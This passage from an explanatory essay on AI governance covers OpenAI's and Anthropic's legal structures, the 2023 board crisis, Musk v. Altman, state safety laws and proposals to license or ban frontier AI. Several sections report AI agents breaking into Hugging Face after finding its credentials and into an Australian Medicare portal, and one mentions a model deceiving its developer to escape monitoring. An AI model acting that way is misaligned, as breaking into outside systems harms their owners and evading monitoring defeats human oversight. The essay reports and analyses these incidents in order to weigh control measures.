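O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the labs set their talk of safety aside when it conflicts with money and control. The episode also shows how much power employees have while a company cannot run without them, since an AI workforce would not have threatened to resign, whether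 to support Altman or to oppose him.

The criticism applies to the argument that a careful developer must build advanced AI first. But criticizing how people use a belief does not show that the belief is false, since a lab's leader can gain from warning about a real danger. O'Sullivan wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident did not involve superintelligence, but it makes it harder to treat every failure of control as hypothetical.

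Many people who take the danger of advanced AI seriously want the labs to have less power. In a *Journal of Democracy* essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that superhuman AI is coming sooner than expected and that a few people may control it. He calls such control "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy". In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) describes the labs' technology as extremely dangerous and attacks them for deploying it without the public's consent. Common Dreams reports that in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese experts together at the US Capitol and called for progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence.

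O'Sullivan's proposals depend partly on the warnings he distrusts. He suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous AI research. Whoever decides which research is most dangerous would naturally consider the risk of losing control of a system. His criticism is most useful as advice about whom to trust. A lab leader who warns of catastrophe is more credible if they also accept oversight they cannot later remove.

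### One project or several: a worked example

Merging projects may make people less likely to lose control of AI but more likely to lose power to whoever runs the merged project. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects can offset each other. It treats the two risks as independent, so the chance of avoiding both is the product of the chances of avoiding each.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Power grab | At least one of the two |
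|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Several projects | 20% | 3% | 22.4% |
| One project with weaker checks | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |

In the first row, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of at least one is 19%. With these figures, one project is safer than several, but several become safer if the single project's risk of a power grab rises from 10% to 15%. The two arrangements are equally risky at about 13.8%, so a difference of a few percentage points, far smaller than anyone could measure today, reverses the ranking. The ranking also reverses if the single project's figures stay at 10% but racing does less harm than the example assumes, so that several projects have only a 16% risk of losing control.

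The result also depends on whether the two disasters are independent. They may well occur together, because a plotter who puts AI systems in charge of weapons and ministries gives misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to take over. If the disasters overlap as much as possible and each keeps the same probability, the total risk equals the larger of the two probabilities. That is 15% for the single project with weaker checks and 20% for several projects, so the single project is again safer.

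The calculation also treats both disasters as equally bad. Someone might think a dictatorship is half as bad as losing control of AI, perhaps because people could eventually overthrow it. If the risks are again independent, that person should prefer the single project until its risk of a power grab reaches about 25%. Someone who expects AI to make a dictatorship permanent would accept only a much lower risk.

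We cannot yet get reliable probabilities for these risks from expert surveys. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, those who rated the concentration of power gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. For misalignment, the estimates were about 17% and 9%. But the survey's definition of concentrated power included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and its definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, and the experts did not compare the risks of one AI project with those of several.

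Better evidence on loss of control could come from the labs' records. Investigators could check whether a lab tests its models for less time, or ignores more alarms, when a rival is close behind than when it has a comfortable lead. If the lab behaved much the same in both cases, the example's 20% for several projects would be too high compared with its 10% for one. Records from government laboratories that do other dangerous work without competitors could show whether a monopoly stops after a bad test.

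To help estimate the risk of a power grab, researchers could run blind trials in which one team secretly trains a model to favour a particular person and independent auditors try to detect the bias. If the auditors rarely succeeded, that would be a reason to raise the estimated risk for every arrangement, but especially for a single project, which has fewer outside experts watching it. Regular reports on how far each lab's best internal model is ahead of anything outsiders can use would show whether competition still works as a check. Governments could also publish which military and administrative decisions still need several people's consent, and who can change that requirement.

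## Binding a company to a mission

OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal structures that aim to stop investors' desire for profit from overriding a public purpose. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, describes Anthropic's structure as one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen. If such structures work, a country could leave advanced AI in private hands without leaving it to the people most driven by profit. But a mission in a company's charter does little if nobody can enforce it, or if the people it restrains can vote it away.

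### Five legal devices

The two companies have used five devices between them.

| Device | What it binds | Who can enforce it | How people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity's directors, who choose the company's directors and must serve the charity's purpose | The state's attorney general | Reorganise or sell the company, if the attorney general does not object |
| Profit cap | How much each investor can receive | The nonprofit, which gets the excess | Renegotiate with the investors |
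| Public benefit corporation | Directors, who must weigh a public benefit alongside profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A majority vote of shareholders, unless the charter requires more |
| Trust that elects directors | Who sits on the board | Whoever the trust agreement names | Whatever route the trust agreement and charter allow |
| Special founder share | The result of shareholder votes | The founders | It lapses when too few founders remain |

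A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must use its money and property for its stated purpose, and the attorney general can sue them if they don't. Donors usually can't sue, because the money is no longer theirs. A nonprofit may sell a business it owns, but only for a fair price, so the attorney general has a say when a charity reorganises a valuable company.

Delaware law sets an undemanding test for how directors of a public benefit corporation balance competing interests. Directors pass if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and chose something that a person of sound judgment might approve. Two boards could make opposite decisions about releasing the same risky model and both comply. Experts interviewed for Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway even in deciding how to measure whether it benefits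 society.

Public benefit corporation law mainly protects directors who already want to be careful. The Associated Press uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022 as an example of how profit and the public good can conflict. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who are selling it for cash must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse the highest bidder because they think the sale would harm the public, but nothing obliges them to.

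Members of the public can't sue over this duty, but shareholders can if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made enforcement easier. At the offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026), about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million, so a campaign group with a wealthy backer could buy enough to sue. The group would still have to convince a court that no sensible director could have made the decision.

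A trust that elects directors relies more on people than on rules. The ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's offers a precedent. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the arrangement was ill-considered because the board's members could do whatever they wanted, no matter how much it hurt Unilever, and nobody could easily remove them.

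Unilever got around them in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which carried on selling the ice cream. An AI company could try something similar by moving its best model to another firm. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's charter requires the company to warn its trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trust's directors a chance to object.

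A special founder share fixes the founders' percentage of the vote, no matter how many ordinary shares the company sells. It keeps out investors who don't care about the mission, but it doesn't bind the founders to that mission.

### OpenAI from charity to capped profit

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and counter Google's influence. Musk gave about $44 million and other donors gave about $90 million. By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars.

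In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

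A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, and its founders thought AGI might make it one. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and each could take out 100 times their money, or $1 trillion in total. The table compares what the nonprofit would get under this cap with what it would get from an ordinary 26% stake, which it received in 2025.

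| Total profit to share out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these invented figures, the cap is better for the nonprofit once profits pass about $1.35 trillion. Lower caps for later investors would reduce that threshold. The cap would therefore do little for the nonprofit if OpenAI became a successful software company, but a great deal if it came to supply most of the world's labour. It protected against extreme concentration of wealth, and OpenAI gave it up in 2025, when such profits seemed much less far-fetched than in 2019.

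### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors were within their rights. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board and could not block the decision.

Fortune reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. They complained in their letter that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, since its purpose was to make AI benefit everyone, not to keep OpenAI in business. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same kind of models at a company with no such mission. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about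 to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had voted him out left.

The evidence is mixed on whether profit won out over safety in this episode, as critics often claim. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, while Fortune describes safety as reportedly part of the reason. The directors could not point to a particular dangerous system, and they gave little explanation for their decision. Clear evidence of danger might have helped the board keep the support of more staff.

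The crisis is better evidence that legal control of a lab can mean little in practice. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made their threat to leave credible, which let them overturn a decision that no investor could have overturned by voting. A single national project would not face this threat, which could be an advantage or a drawback.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit with little control. Former employees and others objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October.

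The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for 26% of the company. Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to just under a quarter. The Foundation also has the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which restores part of what it would have gained from enormous success.

The agreement with California guarantees the Foundation's power over the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. It also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because directors can't use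 those interests to justify a risk.

The attorneys general also tried to make the two boards somewhat more independent of each other. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it, and the Foundation had a year to find at least one more director who served only the Foundation. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

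Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that these terms protect the public better than OpenAI's earlier plan. She still worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the arrangement works, because neither body has to publish much.

Two elected attorneys general, who have many other duties, enforce OpenAI's agreement. They can sue the company for breaking it, but they can also agree to change it, and a future attorney general may care less about AI safety than about keeping a large employer in the state.

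### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He filed in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He argued that he had given his money to a charity, and that Altman and others had used it to build a business to enrich themselves. Altman's side replied that Musk was trying to slow a competitor, and OpenAI countersued on those grounds in April 2025.

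Musk had fewer legal means of challenging OpenAI's restructuring than the attorneys general had. California's attorney general declined to join his lawsuit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. In May 2025 she dismissed his claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let claims of fraud and unjust enrichment proceed. Twelve former employees filed a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Shortly before the trial, Musk asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from the board.

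The trial began in late April 2026. Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about advanced AI for years. He testified about winner-take-all competition to build AGI, in which coming second is worth almost nothing. His point is awkward for both sides because it suggests that competition could push a charity to drop its restraints, and that the for-profit company Musk wanted to control in 2017 would have faced the same pressure.

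Gonzalez Rogers did not let Russell discuss whether AI might wipe out humanity, because existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. This was legally reasonable, since the danger of extinction has little bearing on whether Altman broke a promise to a donor. But as a result, the most prominent court case about an AI company's mission did not cover the danger that the mission was partly about.

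On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The time limit for such a claim generally starts when someone knows, or should know, about the alleged wrong, and OpenAI had opened its profit-making company to investors in 2019. The case shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a company's mission. A company can move away from its purpose gradually over many years, and by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the early steps.

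### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust owns a single share, which carries no claim on profits and serves mainly to elect and remove some of the company's directors. Its trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added a second special share for the founders. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) confirms that the final prospectus kept the plan from October's preliminary filing. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, though one of those choices needs additional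 approval.

So the founders can win every ordinary shareholder vote but can't choose most of the board. Holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, Lichtenberg reports from the preliminary filing. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither has a general vote.

The founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces their financial reason to take risks but not their control, because each could give away 98% of those shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

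In 2017, Musk asked for a majority of OpenAI's shares, and his co-founders refused because they feared one man's control of AGI. Anthropic's founders have some of the control he wanted, but seven people share the company's controlling vote, and a trust with no financial stake picks most of the board. If most of the seven can't agree, their vote is divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. This arrangement is safer than a single founder's majority, provided that the seven don't just follow their chief executive and that the trust uses its power.

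The trust has been slow to do so. loops points out that one of its four directors resigned in May 2026 and that it had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others on anything Amodei cared about, even though the trust had the right to a majority. The trust also had an empty seat of its own when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

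### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe. The trust was an experiment, and investors would have been reluctant to put billions into a company if five people they didn't know could ruin it.

According to loops, the charter that applied before the listing contained no such override. It let the company convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. The override must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. A related voting agreement was also secret, so the public knew that the trust had power over the board but not on what terms. The voting agreement might, loops notes, bind the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

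As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders need the employees' help to overrule the trust after the listing. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that carries no claim on profits and lets them vote only on limited matters such as this. Outside investors can't remove the trust by buying more ordinary shares, and the founders can't remove it alone.

Giving employees this role could protect the trust or weaken it. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, and they would probably resist founders who wanted to abolish the trust for money. But most also own ordinary shares, and their pay depends on the company's success. If the trust's directors stopped a profitable project over the founders' objections, the people who could overrule the trust would be much like the employees who got OpenAI's board to reverse its decision in 2023 by threatening to resign,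 except that they would have a formal vote.

Anthropic can hold the trustees to their duties by enforcing the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders that have held enough stock for long enough. The trust exists for the long-term benefit of humanity, but nobody outside the company and its investors has the right to take it to court.

The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. If the trust's share passed to someone who didn't care about the mission, directors would still have to weigh the public benefit. These provisions protect Anthropic well against a hostile buyer, but less well against a gradual shift in the priorities of the people already in charge.

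Anthropic also qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because of the trust's power over the board, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, KSL reports. The trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means that Amodei, one of the people the trust is supposed to oversee, learns of each new trustee in advance. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders also helped to select the first trustees. He called the reliance on these few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

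### What the listing did to the pressure for profit

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares, including extra shares the banks had an option to buy. The public offering was worth about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. After costs and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

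Public shareholders usually push a company to grow. They have little power over Anthropic, because they can't win a vote and a falling share price would not by itself remove the founders. But a lower price would make employees poorer and new shares less useful for raising money, so a founder who ignored the market for years would find it harder to hire people and finance the company.

Anthropic's suppliers have more direct influence. Several of the seven buyers sell it chips or computing power, and their contracts set out what happens if it misses a payment or delays a project. For example, AMD will buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips, so a long halt in building data centres would delay some of that money, though the sum is small compared with what the listing raised. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used its rights under these contracts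 to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more in total, roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. The proceeds of the listing would cover that year's payments even if Anthropic earned nothing, not counting salaries and other costs. Anthropic would also keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, so it could afford to pause for several months. A pause of several years would be hard to afford, because Anthropic can pay the rest of the $900 billion only if its revenue keeps growing.

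### Whether the structures answer the two arguments

These structures relieve only part of the pressure to race. They stop investors from forcing a careful company to hurry, but rivals can still take its customers and researchers, and Anthropic's charter does not constrain OpenAI. Anthropic's founders have secure control, yet the company is still unwilling to slow down alone.

The profit cap was the only device that could have weakened the motive to race, because it made winning worth less to investors. In Gan's model, halving the prize for all three racing labs lowers the cut in accumulated hazard that each would require to accept a month's delay from 8.3% to 4.5%. A cap at only one lab would do much less, and it would not weaken the motive of leaders who want to win for reasons other than money. No frontier lab now has a profit cap.

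These structures can help against loss of control only by giving a veto to people who can recognise an unsafe system and are willing to leave it switched off. Trustees who own no shares in the company are more likely to be willing than directors who would lose a fortune. Anthropic does better than OpenAI on this point, because the OpenAI Foundation's board overlaps with the company's and the Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI.

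OpenAI is better placed to recognise danger because Kolter and Christiano are both technical experts on AI. Anthropic's four trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They may be excellent at choosing directors, and they can ask for advice, but they would have trouble judging for themselves whether a new model's reasoning was still a reliable guide to its intentions. Mowshowitz likewise sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety.

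### Who could stop a training run

At both companies, only the managers who decided to start a training run could stop it at short notice. Everyone else would have to act through other people or wait.

| Who might stop it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Can stop at once, and did so twice in 2026 | Can stop at once |
| The company's board | Can order a halt; must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety | Can order a halt; must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit |
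| The mission's guardian | The Foundation can replace the whole board; its safety committee can halt a release | The trust can replace four of the seven directors |
| Shareholders | Can't choose directors; the Foundation does | The founders' share chooses three directors |
| Officials or courts | Attorneys general can enforce the 2025 agreement | Shareholders can sue over the public benefit |

The Foundation's safety committee has the most explicit power in the table, but its express right to call a halt applies only to releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on research models that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack. The committee can also demand changes to safety procedures, and a broad reading of that power might cover training, though nobody has tested it in public. Inside OpenAI, a group advises on risks,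 but Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Anthropic's trust has less direct control over such decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Frazier found no clear rule in the prospectus requiring the board, rather than management, to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

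Suppose an Anthropic researcher thinks a training run is dangerous, but Amodei wants to continue because a rival is close behind. The researcher might go to the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If they agreed with the researcher, they would need a vote of the full board. All four of the trust's directors would have to vote for a halt if the three directors elected by the founders opposed it, so the run would continue if even one of the four was absent or unconvinced. If the trust's directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but only after hearing of the danger, understanding it and finding successors.

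That process might take weeks. It could work for a foreseeable decision, such as whether to begin a very large run next spring. It would be too slow for a failure like the one in July, when agents found Hugging Face's credentials and attacked within days. An outside body would be more useful in an emergency if staff could report to it directly and it could suspend a run first and debate the suspension afterwards.

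Neither company's guardians have yet stopped anything that management wanted to do for commercial reasons. Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were costly, but its managers chose them. If directors ever impose a pause on unwilling managers, they will need enough staff to stay. In 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was enough to defeat the board, and several more well-funded labs would now compete to hire anyone who left.

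## Public control: testing, licensing and ownership

A company's mission binds only that company, and usually only its own managers can stop a training run quickly. A government can make rules for every developer in its territory and punish those who break them. The main proposals for public control differ in how much power they would give officials.

| Proposal | What officials could do | Effect on competition | Effect on loss of control |
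|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit | Read safety plans and incident reports; fine companies that don't comply | Slight: rivals can see one another's standards | May reveal a danger but can't stop it |
| Power to block a model | Keep an unsafe model off the market | Domestic rivals must all pass the same tests | Stops unsafe releases but not unsafe training |
| Prohibition | Forbid the most capable systems and approve plans for others | Halts the race at home | Stops dangerous development in one country |
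| Public ownership | Direct the company | Can end rivalry among labs with the same owner | Depends on how careful the owner is |

### Disclosure and audit

Three American states have laws that make frontier labs explain how they manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

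New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, which no earlier state law required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

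CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A legal duty is still worth having, because a lab can't drop it when a rival becomes careless. But California holds a developer only to its own framework, which it may rewrite if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. Competition can therefore keep lowering the standard the law enforces.

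The fines are also small. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes' income.

Reporting deadlines could make more difference, if they apply. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), an essay critical of the labs, recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A 72-hour deadline might not have helped, because under California's definition a loss of control is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also qualifies, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that neither the Medicare break-in nor the attack on Hugging Face met the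 definition.

Görgen also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. The employees were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If the report is right, it is some of the most direct evidence that commercial pressure made a lab less careful. SB 53 already protected some employees who took such a warning to the authorities, but it gave the authorities no power to stop the tests.

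### Power to block a model

Dario Amodei used to think that laws should require no more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. Anthropic had seen this problem in its own safety policy. He writes that a company with a fixed list of requirements can easily end up devoting 95% of its compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little. By June 2026 he had concluded that the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Claude Mythos could do to computer security. He wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

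The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply to developers that build models using more than 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. To be covered, they must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

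Each developer would test its models for these risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company would see the full report, try the company's most capable models and publish its own assessment. Companies might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

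A government agency could then act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also proposes that some fines rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would correct the main weakness of the state penalties.

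Anthropic presents the blocking powers as options and lists possible limits on them. The agency might, for example, have to go to court for each remedy or be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would make officials depend heavily on the evaluators. If an evaluator wrongly called a model safe, government scientists who disagreed could do nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must always be able to act when private evaluators fail. OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days before Anthropic's. The evaluator in that plan cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

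A shared test would relieve some of the pressure to race, because no American lab could get ahead of another by skipping it. But the thresholds would exempt a lab with no products that spent $900 million a year on research, however capable its models were.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports two of his objections, one of which is that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei replies that the company tries to design rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones, and the exemptions in the framework partly support his claim.

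Sacks also objects that models would wait in line for approval while Chinese labs carried on without such limits. This objection is harder to answer, because the best Chinese models are only months behind and a two-month wait would use up a good part of the American lead. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, such as labelling AI-generated content, but these rules don't slow the training of a frontier model.

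The framework does less about loss of control than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft can't crash before it is built, but an AI model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's research models did in July. Anthropic's risk reports would have to cover models that a company uses internally if they are substantially riskier than its public ones, so an evaluator might have heard about OpenAI's models. But the remedies Anthropic lists all concern deployment, and none would stop a training run. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft.

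Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Trump had signed an executive order under which companies could choose to give the government access to models before release.

A weak national law could also replace stronger state laws. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation say that Congress should not override state laws on frontier AI unless it passes a strong law of its own, and then only on the matters that law covers.

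### Prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban developing superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, puts the pause's threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the same as Anthropic's. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

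After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

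The bill takes the argument from loss of control more literally than any other proposal here. It would prohibit anyone, whatever their motives or legal structure, from building a system that nobody knows how to control. It would also stop American companies from racing one another, since none could continue while the others waited. And it would address danger during training, which Anthropic's framework mostly does not.

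The main difficulty with a ban on superintelligence is deciding what it should cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AGI. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers systems that outperform people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

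But the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and these characteristics are much more common. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six, including the abilities to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive people and to help design biological weapons. Any one of the six would make a system illegal to develop, fund or possess. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, which is risky for researchers when the definitions are this broad.

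Better drafting could fix some of these problems. The bill could require a measured level of ability for each characteristic, or let a developer keep a system whose dangerous abilities it had removed. Casar has also suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement.

The condition for ending the pause is also a problem. A president who opposed the law could appoint a sympathetic secretary, fill the posts quickly and issue lenient rules. A Senate that wanted a longer pause could refuse to confirm anyone. So the length of the pause might depend more on politics than on progress in safety research.

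Some critics object to any ban. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is closer to the sponsors. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not any had been reached.

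*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defends the bill partly as a way to make the labs keep their promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said they would stop development if it got ahead of their safeguards, and the announcement claims that none had taken meaningful steps to follow through. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart, and the bill's sponsors want a regulator to make those decisions.

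Several employees of leading labs endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) nevertheless called it unlikely to pass, because the Republican-controlled Congress had not been able to agree on much milder rules.

### The White House commitment

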